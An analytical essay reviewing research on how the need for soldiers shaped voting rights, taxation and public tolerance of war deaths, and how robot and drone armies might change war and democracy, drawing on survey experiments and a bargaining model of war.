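In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that the poor gained political rights when rulers needed them in large numbers to fight, and gained much less when rulers could raise money and hire soldiers. Their early example is Athens, whose navy needed tens of thousands of rowers. Many of them were citizens too poor to buy armour, and those citizens gained an equal vote in the assembly. Early modern kings, by contrast, bargained mainly with people who could lend them money or pay taxes, so parliaments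 protected property long before they represented the poor. In Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's account, the mass armies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries then brought ordinary men into the bargain.

Athens broadly fits the pattern, but it adopted its main democratic reforms in 508 BC, a generation before it built its great fleet, so the need for rowers may have deepened the democracy without creating it. The democracy also excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners, although some of the slaves and foreigners rowed in the fleet.

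To explain why armies grew so large, Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). Railways made it possible to move and feed enormous armies in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made such armies less desirable. The researchers found little evidence that the French Revolution, which called the whole nation to arms in 1793, was a turning point in the share of people who served. This supports part of the argument about robots, because if technology created the demand for millions of soldiers, it can also remove that demand. Precision weapons had begun to do so before armies had many robots.

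The strongest evidence for a link between service and the vote comes from the years around 1918. In Britain, the Representation of the People Act raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million, as Ticchi and Vindigni report. The act also let servicemen vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. In the United States, President Wilson urged the Senate to give women the vote as "a war measure", and the constitution guaranteed it in 1920.

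Other cases around 1918 fit the bargain badly. Ticchi and Vindigni's list of wartime extensions of the vote includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which all stayed neutral. Their armies were on alert, so rulers may still have wanted loyal soldiers, but nobody had made the sacrifices that the bargain is supposed to reward. Democracy came to Germany and Austria along with defeat and revolution, when rulers had reason to fear armed crowds as well as to reward soldiers. British women had to be over 30 and meet a property test to vote in 1918, which excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. French women did similar work but did not get the vote until 1944. The war made it harder to deny people the vote, but so did the spread of ideas, political movements and fear of revolution across borders.

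### Mass armies that brought no lasting rights

Prussia made the bargain but kept only part of it. After Napoleon defeated its army in 1806, the government abolished serfdom, and in 1814 it required men to serve five years in the army and reserve and fourteen in the militia. In 1815 King Frederick William III promised a constitution with a representative assembly, but he reigned for another 25 years without granting one. Prussia got its constitution only after the revolution of 1848, and a voting system weighted by tax payments kept power with the rich until 1918. Ticchi and Vindigni's model would predict the king's behaviour, since nobody could enforce his promise in peacetime.

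About 34 million people served in the Soviet armed forces during the Second World War, more than a sixth of the population. The survivors came home to the same one-party dictatorship. North Korea keeps more than a million people in uniform, around 5% of its population, and men serve for up to ten years. Eritrea set national service at 18 months in the 1990s, but since its 1998–2000 war with Ethiopia it has kept many conscripts for years, often as labourers. Its government has never put the 1997 constitution into effect or held a national election. All three states relied on police, informers and punishment to maintain a high participation ratio.

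A mass army can even strengthen elites. Jia, Bai and Yang, in *The Nexus of Elites and War Mobilization*, study the Hunan Army, which a Chinese scholar-general raised to suppress the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864. They conclude that elites often mobilise commoners because the elites benefit from war.

These cases show that people who fight do not always gain rights. A ruler's need for soldiers may still give people an opportunity to gain them, but one they can use only if they are already able to organise. Britain had unions, a free press and a growing Labour Party in 1918, and Canadian unions could publicly demand the conscription of wealth. Eritrean conscripts have no independent party or union to bargain for them.

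France's colonies in the First World War come close to a natural experiment on this point. Men born in four towns in Senegal could already vote and had their own member of the French parliament, Blaise Diagne. Diagne supported their conscription and in return obtained a 1916 law confirming their French citizenship. France also recruited well over 100,000 men from the rest of West Africa, many by force. They had no vote or member of parliament and remained colonial subjects.

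The statistical evidence also supports this, although less clearly. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's calculations, mass mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In their other calculation, which accounts for each country's previous tax rate, the figures were about 16 and 11 points, and chance could explain the difference. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to block them. A need for soldiers probably helps people win concessions, but how much they win depends on the strength of both sides.

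Organised people have also won rights when nobody needed them as soldiers. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a great war, and New Zealand gave it to women in 1893. If robots removed the need for soldiers, people would therefore lose one of several sources of power. Those most likely to be harmed are people who have just begun to organise under a weakened dictatorship, since a large war might have given them their best chance to demand concessions.

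### Democracies after the draft

Many democracies have stopped relying on conscripts. Britain ended call-ups in 1960, the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and France released its last conscripts in 2001. All three kept free elections. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has been one of the most stable democracies in Latin America ever since. These countries are strong evidence against the idea that democracy collapses once the state no longer needs ordinary people to fight.

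The economic side of the bargain did not last as well as the political side. The top American income tax rate was 94% at the end of the Second World War and is now 37%. Scheve and Stasavage think that high taxes on the rich lost their most persuasive justification once memories of shared sacrifice faded. The end of mass armies cannot explain the whole decline, because many countries that had never mobilised also cut their top rates. Taxes are easier to reverse than voting rights, since a parliament can cut a tax rate quickly, whereas a government trying to abolish elections would have to overcome courts, parties and voters.

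Older American history is less reassuring, because voting rights won partly through military service lasted only while someone was willing to enforce them. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, gave Black men the vote, partly in recognition of their service in the Civil War. By the early twentieth century, southern states had taken it away from nearly all of them through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. Black soldiers then fought in two world wars, and most of those from the South still could not vote when they came home.

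### How rulers avoided the bargain before robots

Hiring foreigners is the oldest way for rulers to avoid bargaining with their subjects for soldiers. European states relied heavily on mercenaries until the late eighteenth century. *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, an abstract by Alesina, Reich and Riboni posted on Marginal Revolution (2017), links the change from mercenaries to conscripts with elites providing public goods, taking less for themselves and teaching their populations to think of themselves as a nation. If schools and newspapers can persuade people that the war is theirs, the ruler may have to concede less to get soldiers.

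Empires could recruit from people who had no say in their government. More than a million Indians served in the First World War. In 1917 Britain promised India gradual progress towards self-government, and in 1919 it handed control of some provincial matters to elected Indians. In the same year it extended wartime powers to imprison people without trial, and its troops killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar. Indians therefore gained some say in government, but much less than British men did. Because Indians served, British voters had fewer of their own sons in danger.

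The modern solution is a professional army, in which a small number of volunteers accept the risk in exchange for pay, so the government doesn't need the active consent of everyone else. But volunteering supplies enough soldiers only while the war remains small. Britain entered the First World War with volunteers and had to introduce conscription in 1916, when it needed more men than would come forward. In a country with a professional army, all that remains of the old bargain is the prospect that the government will have to turn to the whole population for soldiers.

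### Russia's recruits since 2022

President Vladimir Putin avoided a call-up for the first seven months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 21 September 2022 he ordered the mobilisation of 300,000 reservists, about 0.2% of the population and a tenth of the share that Londoño Vélez counts as mass mobilisation. Hundreds of thousands of men left the country within weeks, and police detained more than 2,000 people at protests. The army got its men and the government survived, but the government did not order a second wave in the following three years, which suggests that it had found the first one politically damaging.

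Russia paid people to enlist instead. In the summer of 2024 the federal signing bonus doubled to 400,000 roubles, and regional governments added their own. The city of Moscow offered 1.9 million roubles and said that a recruit could earn 5.2 million in the first year, around $60,000. Russian officials claimed that more than 400,000 people signed contracts in 2024 and again in 2025. If every recruit had cost 5.2 million roubles, 400,000 of them would have cost about 2.1 trillion a year, or roughly 5% of federal spending in 2024, which is expensive but affordable for a government at war.

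Russia also drew soldiers from prisons and from abroad. The Wagner Group, a private army with close links to the state, recruited about 50,000 prisoners by promising them pardons, and the defence ministry later took over the practice. In late 2024 North Korea, one of the world's most heavily militarised societies, sent around 11,000 soldiers to help Russia recapture its Kursk region. Their families had no way to object in either country.

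Russia shows how far a government can go without a political bargain. It offered soldiers money rather than rights, and recruited disproportionately from poor regions, where the bonuses were worth more and families had less influence. Once volunteers signed, they could no longer choose to leave, because a decree of September 2022 kept contract soldiers in service while the mobilisation remained in force. The need for people limited Putin's choice of method and made the war more expensive to continue, but it did not make him stop.

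### What robots would add

Mercenaries, prisoners and paid volunteers become harder to recruit as deaths mount, so they tend to cost more as a long war goes on. They can also turn on their employer, as Wagner's fighters did in June 2023. Robots usually become cheaper as factories make more of them, and building replacements after heavy losses does not depend on anyone's willingness to enlist. The first-year cost of a Moscow recruit in 2024 would have bought about two Ukrainian ground robots at the $30,000 each that CEPA reports. This comparison leaves out the cost of the robots' crews, but it indicates why a government short of recruits would want robots.

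The largest change would come in long wars. Professional armies already let governments fight small wars without asking much of the population. If robots let them fight large wars the same way, a leader might never have to order the unpopular call-up that Britain needed in 1916 and Russia in 2022. Robots may need to replace only some soldiers, because the leader just has to keep the number of people required below the number willing to sign up for money. Scheve also thinks the high tax rates of the post-war era are unlikely to return, because drones and professional soldiers will probably fight future wars (*Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Stanford News interview).

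In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel extends the argument beyond armies. He notes that democracy has become common only in recent centuries. Industrialisation may have helped to cause its rise, and automation could reverse the effect. If machines make people's labour less valuable, elites have less reason to accept democracy. The same change could lead to demands for radical redistribution, which would make democracy more costly for them. Garfinkel thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the usual form of government again.

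In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, a robot army would remove the elite's military reason to grant democracy and might make democracy more expensive for them. In the invented example, the rich gave up 30% of their income because they would lose even more if citizens refused to fight. With a robot army, they would lose nothing from a refusal, and if most people had no work, voters might ask for much more than 30%. The model has no mechanism for taking democracy away, however.

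An online essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, makes the narrower military argument that states may become able to produce weapons without being popular. One commenter objects that the hard part of controlling a country is persuading people to accept the government, and that no number of robots can protect mines and factories from a hostile population unless the ruler is prepared to kill or expel it. This is a serious difficulty for a conqueror who wants a working economy. But some rulers have been prepared to kill or expel populations, and a ruler who wanted only minerals, dug by machines, would need much less cooperation. Another commenter points out that pikemen, longbowmen and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most countries became democratic. This weakens any theory that weapons alone decide the form of government, but it weakens Garfinkel's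 theory less because he puts more weight on industry.

The best-supported reply to Garfinkel is that institutions can outlive the conditions that created them. Democracies such as Britain and Costa Rica have gone decades without needing most of their citizens as soldiers, and their voters, courts and parties have kept elections going. A democracy's robot army would also start under the control of elected politicians, so people who wanted to end elections would first have to take it over.

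This reply works well against the claim that ending conscription endangers democracy, but it is weaker when applied to full automation, which no country has experienced. When Britain and the United States ended the draft, their governments still needed millions of workers and taxpayers, and they still had human soldiers who might have refused an order to help a president or prime minister stay in office illegally. Costa Rica had no soldiers to refuse or carry out such an order. A government with a large robot army and little need for workers would differ from all three.

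## War deaths, the draft and public opinion

The need for soldiers gave people some power over the terms on which they served. Casualty sensitivity, the degree to which support for a war falls as a country's own dead and wounded rise, could also give them power over whether the war continues. It restrains a government only if people learn of the losses, their support falls, politicians fear punishment, and policy changes. Robots would affect the first step, because there would be fewer losses to learn about.

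### Kant's hesitant citizens

The philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of the argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that if a war needs the citizens' consent, they will hesitate, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces, and can start a war for trivial reasons.

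In Kant's account, citizens have a say in whether to go to war and bear its costs. With robot armies, they would no longer have to fight, but they would still have a say and still face taxes, debt and the risk of devastation at home. Kant also wanted standing armies to disappear in time, because he thought a state that hires men to kill or be killed uses them as machines. Replacing soldiers with robots would meet that objection, but it would also give citizens one less reason to hesitate before going to war.

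### How support falls as casualties rise

The political scientist John Mueller put numbers on the relation in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), using polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold, according to the passages quoted by Miller (2007), in *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, a critical blog post. Casualties here include the wounded and missing as well as the dead. As a formula:

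- support = starting level − 15 × log₁₀(total casualties)

Support therefore falls 15 points as casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000, but it takes another 90,000 casualties to fall 15 points more. Any doubling of casualties lowers it by about 4.5 points. In a passage on Econlib, Mueller attributes the slowing decline to reluctant supporters dropping out early, which leaves a core who are harder to put off.

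The formula implies that robots would have to save a great many soldiers to change public opinion much. Preventing half the casualties in one of these wars would have raised support by only 4.5 points, and preventing nine in ten would have raised it by 15. The formula can't be applied to a war without casualties, because zero has no logarithm.

Support for the Iraq War fell at a lower death toll than the same curve predicts. *Why Iraq war support fell so fast*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that 25% of Americans told Gallup in March 2003 that sending troops had been a mistake, and 54% did by June 2004. Opposition to the Vietnam War did not pass 50% until August 1968. When about 1,500 Americans had died in Iraq, the war was as unpopular as Vietnam had been after nearly 20,000 deaths. On Mueller's slope, a thirteenfold difference in deaths accounts for about 17 points of support,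 so something else must have lowered support for the Iraq War by that much. Mueller thinks the public was less committed to the cause. The Second World War killed far more Americans than Korea or Vietnam, yet in early 1944 only 14% expected that they would come to see entering it as a mistake.

A running total of casualties can only go up, so it is also hard to separate statistically from anything else that changes steadily during a war, including weariness. *Fighting to win* (Sidman and Norpoth, 2012) reanalysed the same two wars with more polls and a method that copes with gaps between them. At first it too found a large effect. In Korea, support for the war fell by about 20 points with a tenfold rise in deaths. That effect vanished once the analysis allowed for the way opinion carries over from month to month and for China's entry into the war in late 1950, which alone lowered support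 by about 22 points. In Vietnam, the effect shrank from nearly 10 points to fewer than 4 once the analysis allowed for the Tet Offensive, the large communist attack of early 1968.

Their monthly figures for Korea show why. The casualty formula predicted 52% support in September 1950 and 47% in December, but the polls found 63% and then 39%. Support fell suddenly when China entered the war, rather than gradually as deaths accumulated. But many Americans also died after China's entry and during Tet, and people hear of a setback and its dead in the same news reports, so separating the two statistically may understate how much the deaths mattered.

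Many people do not know how many soldiers have died in a war. In 2004, the political scientist Adam Berinsky found that many Americans misjudged the death toll in Iraq, and that telling them the true number hardly changed their support for the war. He argues that people mostly take their view of a war from politicians they already trust.

### Whether people expect to win

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler think the public will accept heavy losses if it believes the war is right and will succeed. In *Success Matters*, they argue that the importance of each belief depends on the other, and that the expectation of success matters most. They followed President George W. Bush's approval ratings from March 2003 to the autumn of 2004. His approval rose during the invasion, despite the deaths. It fell as deaths mounted during the occupation, when an insurgency had made the outcome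 doubtful. After the United States handed formal sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004, further deaths no longer had a clear effect.

Approval of a president is a rough measure of support for a war, since it also reflects the economy and other things. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who support a war may tell pollsters it is going well. Other evidence supports these findings, though. Sidman and Norpoth found that the prospect of victory affected support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam among both parties' voters. *Endgame for the West in Afghanistan?* found that support for the Afghan war fell in six Western countries as the war went badly.

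If Gelpi and colleagues are right, robots that spare soldiers but cannot win would keep a war popular only for a while. Robots that won quickly would help a leader even if many soldiers died alongside them. But people judge whether a war is failing partly by its mounting losses, so a government that lost machines rather than soldiers would find it easier to claim that the war was going well.

### What politicians do about it

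The Democrats lost the White House in 1952 under Harry Truman and in 1968 under Lyndon Johnson, during unpopular wars in Korea and Vietnam. Abraham Lincoln in 1864, Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and George W. Bush in 2004 won re-election in wartime, although Lincoln's and Roosevelt's wars had killed far more Americans than Korea or Vietnam. Voters do not reliably punish leaders for war deaths, but leaders may still fear that they will.

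Leaders' fear of the public's reaction to war deaths seems to be stronger than the facts justify. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reviews evidence that American politicians and senior officers consider the public less tolerant of deaths than it is. The standard example of deaths turning the public against a war is Somalia, where the United States began to plan its withdrawal after 18 soldiers died in one battle in 1993, but one study in the review found that support had already dropped before the battle. An exaggerated fear can still restrain a government. But armed robots might then embolden leaders more than polls would predict, because a leader who overestimates the public's aversion to deaths will also overestimate how much freedom the robots bring.

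Governments can also respond to pressure over war deaths without ending the war. Atkinson and colleagues studied American deaths in Vietnam before and after December 1969, when the government began choosing conscripts by lottery. Until then local boards had decided whom to call up, and deaths were 32% higher in counties that were safe for one party than in counties where elections were close. The lottery closed this gap by ending the government's ability to protect voters in close counties, whose support it needed most. The United States then moved to a strategy in which fewer Americans died. President Nixon had started withdrawing troops some months before the lottery, so the lottery cannot explain the whole change in strategy. The war went on until 1973, with more of the fighting left to South Vietnamese soldiers and American aircraft. Pressure over deaths had led the government to reduce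 American deaths while it kept fighting, and robots would give governments another way to do this.

### What a draft does to opinion

A draft extends the risk of death to people who did not choose it. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) described a possible war to Americans and varied whether the army would use conscripts. Support for the war was lower with a draft in several versions of the experiment, and they attributed the drop to self-interest.

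Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found a more uneven reaction in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*. In February 2011 they asked Americans about sending troops to defend South Korea against a threatened invasion from the North. Bringing back the draft lowered support among Democrats but not among Republicans. The drop among Democrats was smaller if the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally between rich and poor. Similar complaints about fairness led governments to tax the rich in the world wars. In some countries, then, a draft might turn only one party's supporters against a war.

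*Caught in the Draft* (2011), by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, studies men who faced a real draft, the Vietnam lottery, rather than people answering questions about an imaginary one. Officials drew birthdays at random, and men with low numbers were likely to be called up while those with high numbers were safe. Erikson and Stoker used interviews from 1965 and 1973 with men who had been in their last year of high school in 1965 and preparing for college. Those with low numbers became more hostile to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote for Democrats. Whether they then served made little difference, so the threat of the draft was enough to change their views. Some of the effect lasted into the 1990s.

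Mueller had found no clear link between opposition to the wars and the personal risk of being drafted. The lottery is better evidence, because only chance separated the two groups. But it covers only young men, and a few million worried young men can move national opinion by only a few points unless their families also react. Members of Congress with draft-age sons apparently did react. The Intercept (2017) reports that, across four wars with a draft, they were 10 to 17% less likely to cast hawkish votes on conscription than members with daughters of the same age.

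### Why countries with conscripts may fight more

Two large comparisons linked conscription with more use of force, the opposite of what we would expect if a draft makes people more reluctant to fight. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James (2003) examined military disputes between states from 1886 to 1992, and Jeffrey Pickering (2011) examined uses of force abroad from 1946 to 2005. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, contrasts these results with the opinion research. He objects that such comparisons treat all conscription alike, from a few months of training for some young men to a wartime call-up of millions, as if any draft were enough to hold a government back.

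Both sets of results could be true for several other reasons. States with dangerous neighbours are more likely to have both conscription and disputes, so the draft may not cause the disputes. Many disputes are small, and a government can send professional units while conscripts stay at home. An existing draft also supplies soldiers before the public has reacted. In July 1965 President Johnson raised the monthly draft call from 17,000 to 35,000 men without asking Congress for a new law. The opposition that Erikson and Stoker measured came years later.

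In *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, the economist Patrick Warren presents a model in which conscription leads to more wars than a volunteer army when a government needs only weak support to start a war, but fewer when it needs strong support.

To see how this can happen, suppose a war is worth 10 to each of 100 citizens. Under a draft, 40 of them are old, exempt or keen to serve and face a burden of 5, while the other 60 face a burden of 15. Support for the war then stays at 40 citizens. With volunteers, everyone pays the same tax to hire them. If the tax is 9, all 100 citizens support the war, and if it is 11, nobody does.

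| Support the government needs | War with conscripts | War with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 citizens | Always possible | Possible if the tax is below 10 |
| 70 citizens | Never possible | Possible if the tax is below 10 |

A draft would therefore restrain a government that needs the support of a large majority but help one that can rely on a minority. Warren's model could explain part of the difference between the opinion experiments and the comparisons between countries, because the experiments come from a democracy while the comparisons include many dictatorships.

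For a leader, a robot force would combine the advantages of a standing pool of conscripts, which is ready before anyone has to consent, with those of a small volunteer army, which puts few unwilling people in danger.

### Voters who pay little for machines

Political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that democracy itself can encourage war when machines do the fighting. In most countries the typical voter earns less than the average income, because a few very rich people pull the average up. That voter pays a small share of the taxes but receives the same protection as everyone else. If the army relies on expensive equipment rather than soldiers' lives, the voter pays less than an equal share for security and will want more of it, including in wars where machines are not the best tool.

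Suppose a weapons programme costs an average of $1,000 a year per taxpayer and is worth $700 to each, so the country as a whole loses. If everyone pays tax at the same rate, a voter on half the average income pays $500 and comes out $200 ahead. If the same protection instead required an equal contribution from everyone, such as a year of service worth $1,000, that voter would lose $300 and vote against it.

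This reverses Kant's reasoning, since citizens who can shift the financial cost of war onto richer people have less reason to hesitate than Kant supposed. Caverley supports his theory with opinion surveys and with the histories of the British Empire, the American war in Vietnam and Israel. Vietnam is a difficult case for the theory, which implies that poorer voters should have been keener on a war fought with so much firepower. Miller reports Mueller's finding that blue-collar workers supported the wars in Korea and Vietnam less than richer Americans did. The draft may explain this, because working-class families also lost relatives in the fighting. If so, replacing soldiers with robots would remove the deaths that had mattered more to these families than having richer people pay for the war.

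How much robots reduce public opposition to war also depends on who pays for them. Scheve expects taxes on the rich to stay below their post-war levels. If so, ordinary voters would pay a larger share. They might also prefer to spend the money on pensions or hospitals. A government can delay both objections by borrowing.

### Replacing troops with drones in an experiment

Walsh and Schulzke tested directly whether Americans are more willing to use force when drones do the fighting. They gave people an invented news story in which al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and planned attacks on the United States. Chance decided which American response each person read about:

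- missiles from drones, with the statement that no American personnel would be at risk
- bombs from aircraft with pilots, with the statement that the militants probably could not hit them
- an assault by paratroopers

Participants then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". One sample of 1,000 adults was representative of the American population. Another 1,202 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

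Walsh and Schulzke found modestly higher support for attacks with drones than for attacks with ground troops, but detected no difference between drones and piloted aircraft. In the representative sample, after adjustment for age, party and other traits, the odds of choosing the strongest support were 28% lower among people who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. If half of the drone group had chosen it, about 42% of the paratrooper group would have. The effect was somewhat larger in the online sample. By the same calculation, the difference between drones and paratroopers was about as large as the difference between two people ten years apart in age, with the older person more willing to attack.

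Large shares of participants supported the attack in all three versions. The threat to the United States probably mattered more than the weapon, since the experiment took place soon after Islamic State inspired attacks in America and Europe. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats. Participants expected more American casualties from a ground assault, but they thought all three attacks were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. This suggests that they preferred drones because of the risk to soldiers. The stories mentioned that risk, which could have produced the result, but the pattern was similar in another experiment in the book that didn't mention it.

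*Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports a series of similar experiments. People saw drones as less risky than ground forces and were more supportive of using force, and the dissertation concludes that drones make it easier to enter a conflict. Walsh and Schulzke also found that support rose, but they doubt that such a small increase would often decide whether a country goes to war.

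Americans already thought of air attacks as safe, so replacing a pilot with a drone changed little. Robots that take over work from infantry, as in Ukraine, would change the risk to soldiers more. The experiment also describes a single raid, before anyone has died, so it cannot show how opinion would develop over years of a war in which most of the losses were machines. If the argument about robots is right, their effect should be largest in such a war. Participants also did not have to decide whether to support the conquest of a peaceful neighbour.

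### Attitudes to military AI in nine countries

If the public objected to autonomous weapons themselves, that could partly replace its objection to soldiers' deaths. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from studying satellite images to running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

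The autonomous system, which could kill without a human decision, had the least support in every country. But most publics did not reject it. Its average score fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

Support for military uses of AI was much higher among people who thought AI was good for society, and somewhat higher among people who thought force was often justified. Moral opposition to autonomous killing lowered support for the autonomous system but not for military AI in general. The researchers were surprised that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. These people may think their country cannot go without a dangerous technology that its rivals will have. If so, warnings about military AI could increase demand for it.

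The survey measured what people think of a technology, and someone who approves of a robot may still oppose the war it fights in. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?* (2025) reports that American support for a military operation depends partly on whether people believe the soldiers want to go. A robot force would have fewer soldiers whose reluctance could reduce public support or whose enthusiasm could increase it.

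### Casualty sensitivity in autocracies

Much less is known about the political effects of war deaths in countries without free elections, where the government can hide deaths, punish people who complain about them and stay in office without the voters' approval. The Soviet Union published its first total for its dead in Afghanistan, 13,310, in May 1988, more than eight years into the war and as its troops began to leave. Russia's defence minister said in September 2022 that 5,937 soldiers had died in Ukraine, and the government gave no new total in the next three years.

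Opinion in Russia did react when the state began calling up reservists that month. The Levada Center, an independent polling organisation, found that the share of Russians who preferred peace talks to continued fighting rose from 44% in August to 57% in October. More than 70% still said they supported the armed forces' actions, though some of them were probably not giving their real views. In an experiment in April 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub found that 68% of Russians said they supported the war when asked directly, but only about 53% did when the method concealed their individual answers. The shift after the call-up resembles the American evidence on the draft, but it did not change the government's war policy.

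Russia's earlier war in Chechnya shows that a competitive election can add to the pressure war deaths put on a leader. In 1996 journalists could report the deaths, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election. He agreed to a ceasefire about three weeks before the vote, and the fighting resumed after he won.

A dictator has more to fear from the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. In a military regime these may be a few generals, who seldom have sons in the infantry but may lose their own positions if the country loses the war. Argentina's ruling junta removed its leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. About 650 Argentines had died, a small number for a country of nearly 30 million, and Galtieri lost power because of the defeat rather than the deaths.

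Robots that only saved soldiers' lives would therefore relieve less public pressure on a dictator than on an elected leader, because the dictator faced less to begin with. If robots made victory more likely, they could help either leader.

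## Whether leaders use force more when no soldiers are at risk

Polls and survey experiments record what voters think of an attack, but leaders decide whether to launch one. Leaders have to weigh the losses they expect from fighting against what the other side would concede without a fight. If robots reduce those losses, leaders may attack more often, or they may demand more and get it without fighting. Political scientists use a bargaining model to work out which to expect.

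### A bargaining model of war

James Fearon set out the standard bargaining model of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a province. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses c_A from the fighting and B loses c_B, measured on the same scale, so war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

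Both sides prefer any division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to a war. If p is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.2, A's share could be anything between 0.3 and 0.7. Robots that cut A's cost to 0.05 would raise the lower limit to 0.45. A would be harder to satisfy, but both sides would still prefer any share between 0.45 and 0.7 to war. Lowering A's cost therefore does not cause war by itself in this model, because something must also stop the two sides from reaching a deal.

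One obstacle is that B knows how much a war would hurt it and A does not, and B has reason to act tougher than it is. Suppose A makes one demand, which B must accept or fight. A knows only that c_B lies between 0 and C, with every value equally likely. If A demands p + d, B fights whenever its cost is below d, which happens with probability d/C. A's expected result is then:

- p + d × (1 − d/C) − c_A × d/C

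A higher d gets A more if B gives in, but makes war likelier. The expression is largest when d = (C − c_A)/2, which gives:

- A's best demand = p + (C − c_A)/2
- probability of war = 1/2 − c_A/(2C)

These formulas hold while c_A is smaller than C. If it is larger, A demands only p and B always accepts.

With C at 0.4, cutting A's cost from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the probability of war from 25% to about 44%. With p at 0.5, A's demand also rises from 0.6 to 0.675, so B loses more even when it gives in.

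The result depends on who has the robots. The next table shows this, assuming that robots cut their owner's costs by three quarters and change nothing else.

| Who has robots | A's cost | B's highest possible cost | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25% |
| A only | 0.05 | 0.4 | 44% |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.1 | 25% |

When only B has robots, A knows that B would rather fight than give up much, so A demands no more than p. When both have robots, the risk returns to its original level, at least in this simple model. The model leaves out the questions that Gartzke's theory of automated war addresses.

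It also matters who makes the offer. If B makes it and knows A's costs, B offers just enough to prevent a war, however low those costs are. If B is unsure of A's costs, robots could make war less likely by reducing B's doubt about whether A is willing to fight. Suppose B's cost is 0.1 and B knows only that A's is between 0 and 0.4. By the same reasoning as before, the probability of war is 37.5%. If robots lower A's highest possible cost to 0.2, the probability falls to 25%.

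The formula for war does not include p, the chance of victory. Robots that make A stronger therefore lead to larger demands but not more wars, provided both sides agree on how much stronger A has become. They may well disagree about weapons that nobody has used in a large war.

The model includes only the losses and risks that matter to whoever decides, so a dictator may count few of the soldiers' deaths. The price of the machines and the danger of retaliation also count, and robots remove neither.

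### Why safe weapons appeal to democracies

Democracies rarely fight one another, but they often fight other states. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, trace both patterns to the same causes. Voters in a democracy tend to dislike military spending and the deaths of their own soldiers, and they expect their government to respect the laws of war. These preferences restrain a government when war conflicts with them. Uncrewed weapons look cheap and precise and put no pilot in danger, so they seem to satisfy all three preferences, which then no longer restrain the government.

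Sauer and Schörnig point out that Kant expected citizens to be cautious about war, not to refuse it under all circumstances. They think drones matter most in wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions, where the public has little tolerance for deaths. A government in such a war may halt operations to avoid casualties and so never reach its goal. Governments have tried to avoid this by hiring private military companies, or by bombing from the air while local allies fight on the ground, with mixed results, and machines offered another way.

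Sauer and Schörnig argue that drones have a special appeal to democracies. They report that 34 countries had medium or heavy drones in 2011, and 24 of them scored at least 6 on an index of democracy that runs from −10 to 10. Wealth could explain this, since most rich countries are democracies. Sauer and Schörnig reply that even rich governments have to choose what to buy. In 2004, for example, the US Army gave up its fast, stealthy Comanche helicopter for drones that were slower and easier to detect.

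Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 in *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022) and found that this pattern did not last. Non-democracies became more likely to seek and obtain armed drones after 2011, when China began to export them. Supply seems to have mattered at least as much as voters' preferences. This weakens Sauer and Schörnig's account of who buys drones, but not their claim that a democracy with drones will use force more readily.

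Sauer and Schörnig also doubt that the advantages are as large as they look. They cite a report by the journalist David Axe that a single Predator or Reaper, the best-known American armed drones, could need up to 170 people to fly it, repair it and process its images. Rivals can copy the technology for less than it cost to invent. Enemies who cannot reach any soldiers may attack civilians in the drone owner's country. In the bargaining model, a leader could overestimate how much drones reduce the losses and expense of war, and start one that brings more of both than expected.

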